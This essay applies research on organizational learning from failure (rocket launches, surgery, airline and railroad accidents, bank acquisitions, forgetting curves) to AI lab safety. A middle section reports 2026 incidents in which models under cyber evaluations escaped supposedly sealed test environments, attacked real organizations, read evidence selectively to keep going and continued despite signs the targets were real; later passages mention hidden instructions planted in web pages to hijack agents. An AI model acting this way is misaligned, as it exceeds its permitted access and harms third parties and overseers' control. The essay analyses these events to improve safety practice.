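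Two deaths close together might have a common cause, such as a shortage of experienced staff that month, so one cannot conclude that a death makes a centre worse at transplants. The researchers adjusted for many characteristics of patients and donors, but had no records of individual surgeons or who else was in the operating room.

The test is also better at detecting fast learning than slow. A centre's transplants were just under nine days apart on average, so ten of them took about three months. The Columbia investigation took months, and NASA then had to carry out the recommendations. If a transplant centre spent half a year reviewing a death and then changed its procedures, this test could easily miss the improvement. Some patients were also so ill that centres may have had little to learn from their deaths.

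### How much of the earlier evidence survives

Bennett and Snyder say that their result does not rule out learning from failure or necessarily refute the studies that found it. Those studies vary the standard model in ways that may reduce the problem, and Bennett and Snyder did not rerun each one.

The rocket study found that past failures appear to help and past successes don't. That finding is still in some doubt, because the faulty method tends to produce the same pattern in random data. Madsen and Desai discounted old experience, so their totals would drift less than plain counts, and the false effect may be smaller in their data than in the simulations. But the figures of 89 and 34 percent come from the same model, so they aren't independent support for it.

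This objection is less of a problem for the results on surgeons' own experience. In random data, a surgeon's past failures would seem to make her next patient safer, and her past successes would seem to put the patient at risk. KC and colleagues found the opposite in both cases, so the induced slope probably didn't create their result and may have hidden part of it. Their finding about the failures of a surgeon's colleagues is less secure because it was only weakly significant and because totals that drift can still distort the significance test, even though the argument about runs doesn't apply directly to other people's outcomes.

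The critique won the 2026 best paper award from *Strategy Science*, the journal that published it. The awards committee wrote that in this case qualitative studies are more informative than large statistical samples unless researchers apply the suggested remedies, and that the same flaw could affect research on acquisitions, alliances and managers' careers (Academy of Management, *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, 2026). Researchers have continued to cite the critique in leading management journals, but Madsen and Desai do not seem to have published a direct reply.

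Newer launch data doesn't resolve the disagreement. Su, Yang and Sweeting (2026), in *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry*, model the American industry since 2002. In their model, each family of rockets gains know-how from launches and loses some of it over time. Know-how lowers the manufacturer's costs and makes the rocket more valuable to the government, and they interpret this added value as coming from greater expected reliability. Because they don't separate failures from successes, they avoid the faulty method but can't show which taught more. They also build learning into the model and set the rate at which know-how fades instead of estimating it.

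*Failure is an Option* (2024), a case study of SpaceX and its reusable boosters, argues that a company willing to fail can produce disruptive innovations if it has suitable processes. But SpaceX is one very successful company, and some companies with the same attitude may have gone bankrupt before anyone studied them. A failure that helps a company invent a better rocket may also be unacceptable when the goal is to prevent harm.

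Psychologists also disagree about how individuals learn from failure. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) contrast experiments in which people learned less after failure with applied research suggesting that errors help because they attract attention and make people think harder. *You Think Failure is Hard?* offers one explanation for the conflict, arguing that failures often contain high-quality information that people could use to predict success, but that barriers keep them from using it. On that view, how much people learn from a failure depends heavily on whether they get past those barriers.

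### Near misses

The rocket and surgery studies sort every outcome into success or failure, which is easy when a patient dies but much harder when luck prevents harm.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers fail to learn from near misses because they treat them as successes and feel safer afterwards. They distinguish the risk a person feels from the risk she would calculate from statistics. This distinction matters because surviving a danger can be a good reason to feel safer. A driver who doesn't know how dangerous a road is learns a little from each trip without an accident, but if she already knows the accident rate, another safe trip should hardly change her estimate.

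Dillon and Tinsley tested this in an experiment in which everyone received data about failures, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. People who had read about near misses tended to feel less at risk and to choose the riskier option, even though the paragraph could have served as a warning. Both groups had the same failure data, so the extra willingness to take risks came from how people felt about that data.

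Near misses can make people more complacent or more cautious. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined decisions such as whether to evacuate before a hurricane and how to run an oil rig when a storm is coming. People tended to relax if they saw the near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and to take precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

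Staff at an AI lab can also describe the same event as a success or a failure. When a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet in September, a quick alert followed. Engineers could rightly see the incident as proof that monitoring works or as proof that the sandbox failed. Research on near misses suggests that the company will take more precautions if its staff remember the incident as a sandbox failure.

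### What a clean launch can teach a lab

An organization usually knows within minutes that its rocket has failed, but the launches an AI lab counts as successes can include failures that nobody noticed, as well as near misses.

Even if the lab noticed everything, a clean record would be weak evidence that it is safe. Suppose one lab has a 1 percent chance of a serious incident at each launch, and another has a 5 percent chance. The safer lab will get through twelve launches without an incident 89 percent of the time, and the riskier lab 54 percent of the time. After twelve clean launches, someone who initially thought a lab was equally likely to be either kind should be only about 62 percent confident that it is the safer kind. An incident at the first launch would make her 83 percent confident that it is the riskier kind.

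This gives some reason to expect failures to be informative, whatever the regressions show. When failures are rare, one failure reveals more about the level of risk than one success, but it doesn't necessarily show how to make a lab safer.

Meanwhile, staff who have seen twelve smooth launches may have become much more than 62 percent confident. They may credit a review process that never caught anything, or conclude that a test they skipped was unnecessary. Growing confident in a practice because outcomes looked good, when the practice did not cause them, is called superstitious learning. Each smooth launch could then make the lab more willing to skip precautions.

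Desai's advice to study small failures and near misses, instead of waiting for a disaster, is sensible even if his rocket estimates are wrong. A lab can follow much of it without a launch. Evaluators can try to make a model fail in a sandbox, and employees can report odd behaviour they see during internal use. When a safeguard breaks, colleagues who did not design it can investigate why, which may help if the surgeons' results apply to labs.

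Even if Madsen and Desai are right that organizations learn most from failure, that is a weak argument for frequent releases, because a lab would learn most from the launches that go badly and harm the public. If they are wrong, the public may be harmed without the lab learning much.

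## Learning from accidents, including other companies' accidents

A lab can learn from a failure without harming anyone if another company has already had the same failure and disclosed it. This is called vicarious learning. Airlines are a good place to look for it because they have shared information about accidents for decades, and their records count accidents rather than cost or labour.

### American airlines

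*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) examined 310 American commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997, using records from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The board defines an accident as an event that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft, and an incident as any other event that affects or could affect safety. The airlines had 1,346 accidents and incidents in total. In an average year, an airline had about four per 100,000 departures.

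Airline accident rates had been falling for decades, roughly along a learning curve. American Airlines' rate fell from 24.8 accidents per million departures in the late 1950s to 3.8 in the early 1980s. Delta's rate was slightly higher in the early 1970s than in the late 1950s, then fell by 86 percent in about ten years. Aircraft and regulation also improved over this period, so the decline alone doesn't show that airlines learned from their accidents.

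Haunschild and Sullivan tested whether airlines with more accidents and incidents over the previous three years had a lower rate the following year. They measured each airline's experience as a stock, giving full weight to events from the most recent year, two-thirds to those from the second year back and one-third to those from the third. They also adjusted for the airline's size, age and profits, the severity of its past events, and the experience of the whole industry.

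Airlines with more past events had slightly lower event rates afterwards. An increase of one standard deviation, or about five past events, predicted 0.2 fewer events per 100,000 departures, about 5 percent of the average rate.

The variety of causes mattered more. The researchers sorted causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and maintenance error, and measured variety with an index:

variety = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ)

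Here pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with one cause scores 0. An accident with two mechanical faults and a pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within individual events predicted 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures. When the researchers measured variety across all of an airline's recent events, the same increase predicted 1.66 fewer, or about 40 percent of the average.

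An airline executive gave the researchers an example of how variety might help. Within a year, one of the airline's pilots took off without de-icing the plane, and a maintenance crew forgot to put covers back on the engines, which lost their oil in flight. Either accident alone would have had an obvious culprit. Because the two looked different, the airline looked for a common cause and found that its emphasis on leaving on time had made both the pilot and the mechanics hurry.

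Haunschild and Sullivan think that varied causes discourage managers from simply blaming the pilot. Airlines with more varied accidents later had fewer errors by pilots, ground crews, flight attendants and maintenance staff. But the data don't show whether the airlines searched more deeply for causes or the pilots learned from the variety themselves. Seeing the same cause repeatedly generally did not make it rarer, except in accidents that had a single cause.

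The large major carriers, most of which fly many types of aircraft, were an exception. The variety of their own accidents made no difference to their accident rates, but the rates of airlines with mixed fleets fell as the industry's total miles flown rose. The researchers suggest this may be because regulators put more pressure on such airlines, and because these airlines are more likely to have departments that analyse accidents elsewhere, which would be vicarious learning. However, the evidence for vicarious learning is weak, because technology also improves and rules tighten as total miles rise over time.

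Bennett and Snyder list the airline study among those whose methods resemble the one they criticize, but did not rerun it. Their criticism probably applies less to it than to the rocket study, because it counts only the last three years' events. But an airline that has had three unlucky years will tend to do better afterwards by chance alone, so the small effect of past accidents is weak evidence of learning. The finding on variety is more reliable, since it doesn't depend on a count of failures. But airlines with more events also tended to have more varied ones, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The overlap is smaller for variety within individual events, and that effect also held up.

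### Railroads and drug makers

Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, compared each railroad's accident rate with its aspiration level, the rate it would regard as acceptable. Railroads near that level learned mostly from their own operations and accidents. Railroads further from it learned less from their own experience and more from other railroads'. If labs behave the same way, those that think their safety record is about normal will pay the least attention to their rivals' accidents.

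*Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, which is also on Bennett and Snyder's list, covers the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. But it measures the cost of accidents instead of their frequency, and a railroad can lower that cost by having cheaper accidents, even if it doesn't have fewer of them.

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler found in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* that drug makers paid more attention to safety after serious errors, but that this attention later faded as other goals took over. An accident elsewhere could in principle renew a company's attention, if the company hears about the accident and takes it seriously.

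### What vicarious learning requires

In *My Accident or Yours?*, Dahlin and Baum distinguish four ways of learning from accidents. A company can analyse its own accidents or copy what another company did after one. It can also adopt the recommendations an outside agency makes after investigating a particular accident, or follow rules a regulator introduces after an agency finds a pattern across the industry.

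All of these except the analysis of one's own accidents depend on disclosure that is detailed enough to act on. An engineer at another company who reads only that "a test environment was misconfigured" won't know which setting to check. Competitors also have to trust the investigator. A company that investigates itself has reasons to choose a flattering explanation, so its rivals may doubt its conclusions.

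American aviation meets these conditions partly through the NTSB. The board is independent of the airlines and of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them. It investigates accidents, publishes narrative accounts of what caused them, and recommends changes but cannot impose them. Airlines can therefore read in some detail about competitors' accidents. According to Haunschild and Sullivan, accident reports are quite accurate because accidents are hard to conceal.

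Near misses are easier to hide than accidents. Airlines reported incidents inconsistently until 1984, when the FAA introduced computerized surveillance and the number of reports rose substantially. Since 1976, NASA has also run a confidential system for pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics who might fear punishment for reporting mistakes and hazards. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it promptly. The system works partly because NASA cannot punish anyone.

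Companies do not always act on even good information. In 1995, British Airways recommended changes to the water deflector on its Concordes. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that Air France had never made those changes.

### The 2026 test incidents

In 2026, AI developers could still largely decide what to tell the public about a near miss. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had also entered outside organizations' systems.

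These three companies' models were taking security tests that were supposed to run in sealed environments. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional target. The environments were connected to the internet by mistake, and the models attacked real organizations. The same security firm, Irregular, was involved in all three companies' tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the company's first disclosures, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds an earlier case that the company's first search had missed. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports Meta's announcement, and ANI's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* gives the dates for Google.

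| Developer and model | Event | Developer found out | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | September 9 |
| Anthropic, three other models | From April | July 23–24 | July 30 |
| Google, a Gemini model | May | Late July | September 18 |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | No date given | No date given | August 5 |

The events from January to May happened before any company had disclosed anything, so they can't show that Anthropic or Google failed to learn from others. Irregular said Meta's case arose from the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*. Meta's case is undated, and the shared cause is consistent with it happening in the same period but doesn't establish that it did.

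Nobody could learn from these events until someone noticed them, and Anthropic had a record of the January break-in for about seven months before noticing it. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organizations in the July disclosure were also unaware of the activity until Anthropic contacted them.

OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began the review two days later and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, and it published them within a week. It also urged other labs to carry out similar reviews. This is a clear case of fast vicarious learning, in which Anthropic's staff learned from another company's accident where to search in their own records.

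The quick search missed the January incident, which Anthropic found only while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was preparing an independent review. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

### How the explanation changed

In July, Anthropic reported that it and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access, that nobody had carefully checked the connections beforehand, and that nobody was monitoring the tests as they ran. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, which had been told that they had no internet access.

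By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and concluded that its models had interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that favoured carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. In one experiment, researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 partway through its incident and made it clearer that the targets were real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

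A lab that read only the July post might have corrected its network settings and stopped there, like the airline that could have blamed one pilot. A misconfiguration is an obvious cause and easy to fix, so finding one can end an investigation early. The incidents also offered less variety than the number of companies suggests, because most of these companies were learning about the same weak point. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's four cases as a problem in the evaluation supply chain, not four independent model failures. Eastern Eye's *After Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta says its AI hacked another company's system* reports that OpenAI also acknowledged an incident in a separate Irregular test.

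None of the incidents involved a launch. The models were running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, as is standard in tests of what a model can do. Anthropic later found that the classifiers on its released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. The company probably would not have learned the same lesson by releasing these models with their safeguards on.

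### Who tells whom

Google's handling of its case shows that whether outsiders learn of an accident can depend on what the company thinks it must report. Irregular told Google about the break-ins in late July, but ANI reports that Google made nothing public until the Wall Street Journal asked. Google said the event didn't warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped each time it detected that it was in a real company's systems. An executive said the model had "acted appropriately".

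The model was right to stop. But aviation counts an event that could affect safety as an incident even if it causes no damage. Google treated the model's good behaviour as the important fact, when the failed containment was at least as important. Dillon and Tinsley found that people who see a near miss as a success tend to take more risks afterwards.

Google informed the three companies and the federal authorities, and Irregular says it notified all the relevant labs in late July. Irregular's customers therefore didn't need a public announcement to learn about the basic fault, but labs that use other testing firms or build their own tests did. Meta promised a full retrospective of its incident, and Irregular said it was preparing a white paper on running such tests safely.

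METR has been more willing to publish its own near misses. In an August security update, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations. It also described two times outside attackers had targeted its systems, with limited consequences, and said it had spent more on security as a result.

### Outside investigators

AI companies have begun to let investigators in, but on terms quite unlike the NTSB's. Anthropic's agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers would get the same access to internal systems as employees.

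The public may see much less than the investigators do. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a three-week pilot review of its monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings. The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from it, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had removed. They said they expected greater transparency in future.

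Labs have good reasons for some secrecy. A detailed account of a weakness in a monitoring system could help somebody exploit it, and AI companies worry that evaluators will carry proprietary information to rivals. But a summary that is safe to publish may be too vague for another lab to use. A confidential exchange among labs could solve part of this problem if they trusted whoever ran it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published findings from its own tests. Eastern Eye reports that it ran 122 cybersecurity evaluations on seven models, and that agents took unauthorized action on the open internet in 10 of them. In July, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during one of the institute's tests. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes a joint review of the incident by the institute and Anthropic, published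 on October 23. The institute was partly investigating itself, because it had run the test, but it added a perspective from outside the company that built the model.

In its own analysis, Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays, and three other models did so in between 0 and 13 percent. An airline can put a crew in a simulator, but it can't rerun the same pilot's decision dozens of times with one fact changed. AI developers may therefore be able to learn more from each accident, which matters when they have so few. Replays are still simulations, though, and a model may act differently in real conditions.

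By September, every major lab had reason to check whether its supposedly isolated models could reach the internet. Yet that month, a model OpenAI was training reached it. This happened late enough to count as evidence that OpenAI had failed to learn from its own experience and other companies'. It is only one case, and it happened during training rather than in an outside firm's test. OpenAI had not prevented another escape, but its monitoring caught this one within minutes, far sooner than Anthropic had discovered the one in January.

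## Rare and dissimilar events in corporate acquisitions

Corporate acquisitions resemble major model launches more closely than the work of airlines and surgeons, who repeat roughly the same task many times. A lab launches a major model only a few times a year, and each model differs from the last. Even an active corporate buyer may make only ten or so acquisitions in a decade, each of an organization with its own staff, systems and customers, and a bad one can be very expensive.

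Acquisitions are also hard to learn from. The buyer has to choose a target, investigate it, negotiate a price and often merge the two organizations. *Acquisition Experience and the Winner’s Curse in Corporate Acquisitions* (2023) argues that this complexity obscures which action led to which result. The results can take years to appear, and by then the acquired company may no longer have separate accounts. An AI lab has the same difficulty working out why few people misused a model, or whether few really did.

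The comparison between acquisitions and model launches is limited because acquisition studies measure financial results rather than harm, and because nobody at the target company is trying to defeat the buyer's safeguards, the way some users try to defeat a model's.

### Lessons that only seem to apply

Early research on whether experience helps acquirers produced conflicting results. In 1985 Kusewitt found that companies that made acquisitions more often had worse long-term financial performance, while two later studies found that experienced acquirers did better. *The impact of organisational and managerial acquisition experience on MA performance* (2014) describes the samples in those two studies as too narrow to settle the question.

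Haleblian and Finkelstein (1999), in *The Influence of Organizational Acquisition Experience on Acquisition Performance*, offered a way to reconcile such results. They used stock market returns to measure the performance of 449 acquisitions made between 1980 and 1992, and found a U-shaped relationship between experience and performance. Companies with no experience or a great deal of it did best, and those in between did worse.

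A company with a few acquisitions behind it may do worse than a complete beginner, who has no habits to misapply. The company has formed habits but doesn't yet know when they apply, so it treats a new target like earlier ones that look similar and misses the differences that matter. With more deals, it gets better at telling which lessons carry over.

Haleblian and Finkelstein give the example of Philip Morris, which bought Miller Brewing in 1969 and integrated it successfully. Philip Morris later bought 7-Up, which it considered "reasonably similar" to Miller's beers, and used the same integration and marketing strategies. It lost $25 million before selling 7-Up.

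No lab has launched enough frontier models to be confident that it has passed the bottom of such a curve. Acquirers' improvement after that point may also not come from learning. Companies whose acquisitions go badly tend to stop buying, so many of the most experienced acquirers may have been good at it from the start.

Haleblian and Finkelstein also found that acquirers did better when a target resembled their earlier ones. But Hayward (2002), in *When do firms learn from their acquisition experience?*, studied 214 acquisitions by 120 firms in six industries between 1990 and 1995 and found that firms did best when their earlier acquisitions were only moderately similar to the new one. Repeatedly buying the same kind of business may give a company only narrow practice, and little carries over between unrelated businesses. Laboratory experiments on related and unrelated tasks can test this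 more cleanly, because the researchers choose the tasks.

Firms in Hayward's sample did better after small losses than after gains, whereas Madsen and Desai found that rocket launch organizations learned more from big failures. One possible reason for the difference is that a rocket explosion is investigated, while an executive who has lost a lot of money on an acquisition may prefer to avoid an inquiry. Hayward also found that earlier acquisitions helped most when they were neither very recent nor long past, which is relevant to how often a lab should release models.

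### Manuals and experience

*Deliberate learning in corporate acquisitions* (Zollo and Singh, 2004) compares two ways a bank can learn to absorb the banks it buys: accumulating experience and codifying knowledge in manuals and other tools.

Zollo and Singh analysed 228 acquisitions in American banking. Banks that had codified more of what they knew about acquisitions got better results, but those that had only made more acquisitions did not. Codification made a bigger difference when the buyer merged the acquired bank more fully into its own operations, which takes more coordination.

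Banks that write manuals may be better run in other ways, which may explain some of the benefit. Zollo argues elsewhere that much of the value comes from the act of writing them. A manager who has to explain a step to strangers must say why she thinks it works, and may find that she doesn't know.

Experience can help even without manuals. In an earlier working paper on acquisitions, Singh and Zollo (1998) found that it improved performance when a company's past deals were very similar. But experience can also make an organization rigid. According to *Learning of Inertia?* (2017), American banks with more integration experience tended to repeat the same decision about whether to integrate a target, and banks that did so tended to get poor results.

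### When confidence grows faster than competence

In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave caged pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they did. The pigeons began to repeat what they had been doing before the food first appeared, such as walking in circles.

Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, applied this idea of superstitious learning to organizations. They point out that in very good times, only exceptionally bad routines lead to failure. An organization can therefore become attached to almost any routine it follows during such times.

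Zollo's working paper *Superstitious Learning Revisited* (2005) describes another way superstitious learning can happen. In Levitt and March's version, people mistake the cause of a result, whereas Zollo considers cases in which they can't even tell whether the result was good. Managers may then treat the number of deals they have done as evidence of their skill, so their confidence rises with every deal whether or not they have learned anything.

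He suggests that this happened to Banc One, an American bank with extensive experience moving acquired banks onto its computer systems. It bought a Colorado bank that had already started moving to new systems of its own. Banc One relied on its established routines and tried to make both changes at once, which led to a long period of instability.

Zollo looked for the same pattern in 167 acquisitions by 29 American banks between 1986 and 1995. In a 1996 survey, a senior manager at each bank rated the bank's past acquisitions on a five-point scale from "many problems" to "great". Zollo compared these ratings with the buyer's stock returns, relative to similar companies, over the three years after each acquisition. The correlation was 0.06, or practically zero.

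He then tested whether banks that thought well of their past acquisitions did better in the next one. They did worse. The more acquisitions a bank had made, the stronger this pattern was, but codification and a more varied set of past targets weakened it. His estimates give this equation:

change in return = −14 − 18 × experience + 19 × codification + 14 × variety

The change is the percentage-point difference in three-year return associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the manager's rating of past success. The other variables are in standard deviations above the average bank. One standard deviation is roughly ten acquisitions for experience and nearly four tools, such as manuals and checklists, for codification.

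| Type of bank | Change in return with higher rated past success |
|---|---|
| Average in every respect | −14 points |
| More experience | −32 points |
| More experience and more codification | −13 points |
| More codification | +5 points |

More experience went with worse results only when banks were also satisfied with their record. Banks with more experience did about 11 points worse among those that rated their record one standard deviation above average, but about 25 points better among those that rated it one standard deviation below.

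*Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* (Zollo 2009), the published version, reports the same overall pattern. But the evidence has several weaknesses. Managers rated all the acquisitions in 1996, so their ratings may not match what they believed when they decided on the next deal. Zollo also did not measure confidence directly. A bank's stock price over three years depends on much besides one acquisition, and these three-year periods overlap when a bank buys several companies in quick succession. With only 29 banks, a few unusual ones could strongly affect the results.

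Bennett and Snyder's criticism of research on failure applies less directly here, because Zollo used the share of past deals that managers liked rather than a running total, and measured the next result differently. A Università Bocconi article about his research extends his warning to turnarounds, reorganizations and entry into new markets. His data cover only bank mergers, so applying the warning to AI launches is a further extrapolation.

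### The evidence from 89 studies

Langosch and Tumlinson, in *Does Experience Improve Acquisition Performance?*, pooled 89 studies covering 83,132 acquisitions. For each study, they calculated a partial correlation, which measures how closely experience and performance are related after controlling for the study's other variables. The average was 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.05. Experience seems to help, but a correlation of 0.03 accounts for less than a tenth of 1 percent of the variation in performance.

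The results differ a good deal between studies. Langosch and Tumlinson record −0.14 for Haleblian and Finkelstein and −0.15 for Zollo and Singh, but 0.14 for both Hayward's study and Zollo's 2009 article.

They found little support for the idea that experience makes acquirers worse, even in particular settings. They argue that for experience to hurt on average, people would have to keep drawing the wrong lesson without ever learning that their experience was no use. This is a serious objection to Haleblian and Finkelstein's explanation but a weaker one to Zollo's, because he gives a reason why managers might not find out that their experience isn't helping.

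Langosch and Tumlinson also suggest that experience helps most when deals are complex, because there is less to learn from simple ones. In 15 studies that covered cross-border deals in several industries and did not rely on stock prices, the average correlation between experience and performance was 0.14. If the same is true of AI, a lab might gain most from its most complex launches.

But many of those 15 studies measured success by asking managers. Among all the studies that didn't use stock prices, experience correlated at 0.13 with managers' own ratings and only 0.03 with accounting ratios. Experienced managers may do better in ways that the ratios don't measure, or they may only think they do, as Zollo would expect. The classification is also questionable in places, since it lists Zollo and Singh's American bank mergers as cross-border deals in several industries.

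Relevant experience may matter more than total experience. *Learning-by-doing*, a study of companies' complete acquisition histories, found that companies expanding into a new line of business did better if they had already made acquisitions in the target's industry. The advantage was greater in more uncertain industries, and the study attributes the advantage to choosing better targets.

This research gives a lab little reason to think that experience will make it worse, or to treat its number of past launches as a measure of safety capability. Applying old lessons to a new kind of product is a plausible danger with good examples, but the statistical evidence for it is mixed.

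### Learning from one event

An organization that can't get many repetitions has to learn more from each one. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organizations try to do this, such as by studying a single event in much more depth or simulating events that did not happen.

Studying an event in depth means recording much more than its outcome. Even a launch without a serious incident involves hundreds of decisions, and people in different jobs will have noticed different things. An evaluator may remember a test with an ambiguous result, while someone in customer support may remember a complaint that took four days to reach anyone who could act on it.

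Near-histories are events that almost happened. Suppose a lab has had four launches, and serious harm would occur only if its misuse filter failed and its reviewers also missed the alert. The filter failed at two launches, and the reviewers missed an alert at one of the others. No launch caused serious harm, so a simple count gives a risk of zero. If the two kinds of failure are independent, a better estimate is 1/2 × 1/4, or one launch in eight.

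Staff can also imagine or rehearse an event that never came close to happening. They might ask what they would have done if the filter had failed on a holiday weekend, then call the people on the duty list to see who answers.

These methods can also make people confident in a mistake, because the results look precise. The most important assumption behind the estimate of one in eight is that the two failures are independent, and the lab has no data on whether they are. If any trick that fools the reviewers would also get past the filter, the risk could be as high as one in four. A lab facing that risk would still get through four launches without harm about a third of the time.

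Similarly, a detailed reconstruction adds facts about one event without adding a second event, and the extra facts can make a wrong explanation more convincing. Levitt and March argue that what organizations learn seems to depend less on what happened than on the beliefs they use to interpret it. People use those same beliefs when they imagine how things might have gone.

March and colleagues acknowledge that the methods they describe don't guarantee valid knowledge. They also distinguish between agreeing on what an event meant and being right about it. People in a review meeting can quickly agree on what a launch meant, especially if they all worked on it, but their interpretation may still be wrong.

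Unlike a bank, which can't replay a merger, an AI lab can replay an incident to test some of its ideas about what might have happened, as Anthropic did with its 2026 break-ins.

### From chat models to an agent

A lab's first four launches might all be consumer chat models that seem to go well. The lab then prepares to release an autonomous agent that can browse the web, send emails and spend a customer's money. The agent uses the same underlying model as the latest chat product, and the same people will run the launch. On Haleblian and Finkelstein's account, this launch is risky because the staff have formed habits and the new product looks familiar.

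The evaluators would probably begin by checking that the agent refuses their collection of harmful prompts. That is a sensible test for a product that only writes text, but an agent that refuses every prompt in the collection could still delete emails a customer needs while tidying her inbox.

Trust-and-safety staff have spent four launches looking for bad customers. With an agent, the customer may be innocent, and the attacker may be someone who hid instructions in a web page that the agent reads. If the staff ban the account in that case, they punish the victim and leave the page in place.

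Incident responders may have learned that they can release a product, watch it and fix what goes wrong. A user can usually ignore bad advice from a chat model, but if an agent sends money to a fraudster, rolling back the model doesn't recover the money. Releasing the agent to 1 percent of customers first would limit how often this happens, but not how much each customer loses.

Zollo's findings suggest that the staff will be least inclined to question these habits if everyone remembers the four launches as successes and nobody wrote down why they went well. A checklist helps only if it includes reasons. Someone could copy "run the refusal tests" into the plan for the agent without thinking. If the checklist also gives the reason, "because this product can do harm only through what it writes", anyone who reads it can see that the agent needs other tests too.

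The lab can check for overconfidence before the launch. Each team writes down how often it expects the agent to take an unauthorized action, and how quickly it expects the monitoring system to notice. Testers then give the agent 1,000 ordinary tasks in a sandbox, with hidden instructions planted in some of the web pages. If the teams predicted two unauthorized actions and the testers find 40, the teams understand the agent much less well than they thought. The test would be just as revealing if the teams couldn't agree on what counts as unauthorized, or if the logs recorded everything the agent wrote but none of its actions.

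Employees could then use the agent for their own work, which would expose it to real calendars and disorganized inboxes while the people who can switch it off are nearby. The lab may still need a public release to learn about deliberate attacks from outside, and by then it should have corrected the habits from its chat launches.

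## How organizations lose experience

An organization can learn the right lessons and then lose them as people leave, skills fade, and unused routines lapse. Researchers call this organizational forgetting. If it happens quickly, a lab's total number of launches is a poor guide to what its staff can do now, and the time between launches matters too.

In 1990, in a study of wartime shipyards, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple replaced the running count of units in Wright's formula with an experience stock:

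E(t) = δ × E(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here E(t) is the stock in month t, q(t−1) is the previous month's output, and δ is the share of the old stock the organization keeps each month. If δ is 1, the stock is everything produced so far, as in Wright's formula. If δ is 0.9, a unit finished last month counts as 1, a unit from the month before counts as 0.9, and a unit from a year before that counts as 0.25.

If δ is below 1 and monthly output is constant at q, the stock grows until it levels off at q / (1 − δ), where the organization forgets as much each month as it adds. An organization that keeps a steady pace therefore eventually stops improving, and one that slows down can get worse.

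### Lockheed's TriStars

This seemed to happen at Lockheed, where labour hours began to rise again after the 112th L-1011. Benkard had complete records for 238 of the 250 aircraft. An ordinary learning curve fit the first 112 closely, with a learning rate of 30 percent. When he fitted the same curve to all 238, the rate dropped to 18 percent and the fit was poor.

He then changed the model so that experience faded over time. An ordinary learning curve that also accounted for the speed of the production line had left about a third of the variation in labour hours unexplained. With forgetting included, less than a tenth was unexplained, and the estimate of δ was 0.952.

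But Lockheed had also changed the product. At around the time hours were rising, it introduced the L-1011-500, which had a slightly different fuselage from the earlier versions. Some of the workers' experience may have been intact but no use on the new variant. Benkard therefore gave each variant its own stock:

stock for one variant = δ × last month's stock + last month's output of that variant + λ × last month's output of the other

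The new term, λ, is the spillover share, the fraction of experience with one product that counts as experience with another. Benkard estimated λ at 0.70, and including it raised the estimate of δ to 0.960. Some of the apparent forgetting in the simpler model was evidently due to trouble with the new variant.

If Lockheed kept 96 percent of its experience each month, about 61 percent remained after a year, and half was gone in 17 months. The 61 percent is between Madsen and Desai's estimates of what rocket organizations keep from failures and from successes. The learning rate in this model is about 36 percent, much higher than Wright's 20 percent, but the two aren't comparable because the model's rate is the fall in labor hours when the stock of experience doubles, and a manufacturer that is constantly losing experience may never double its stock.

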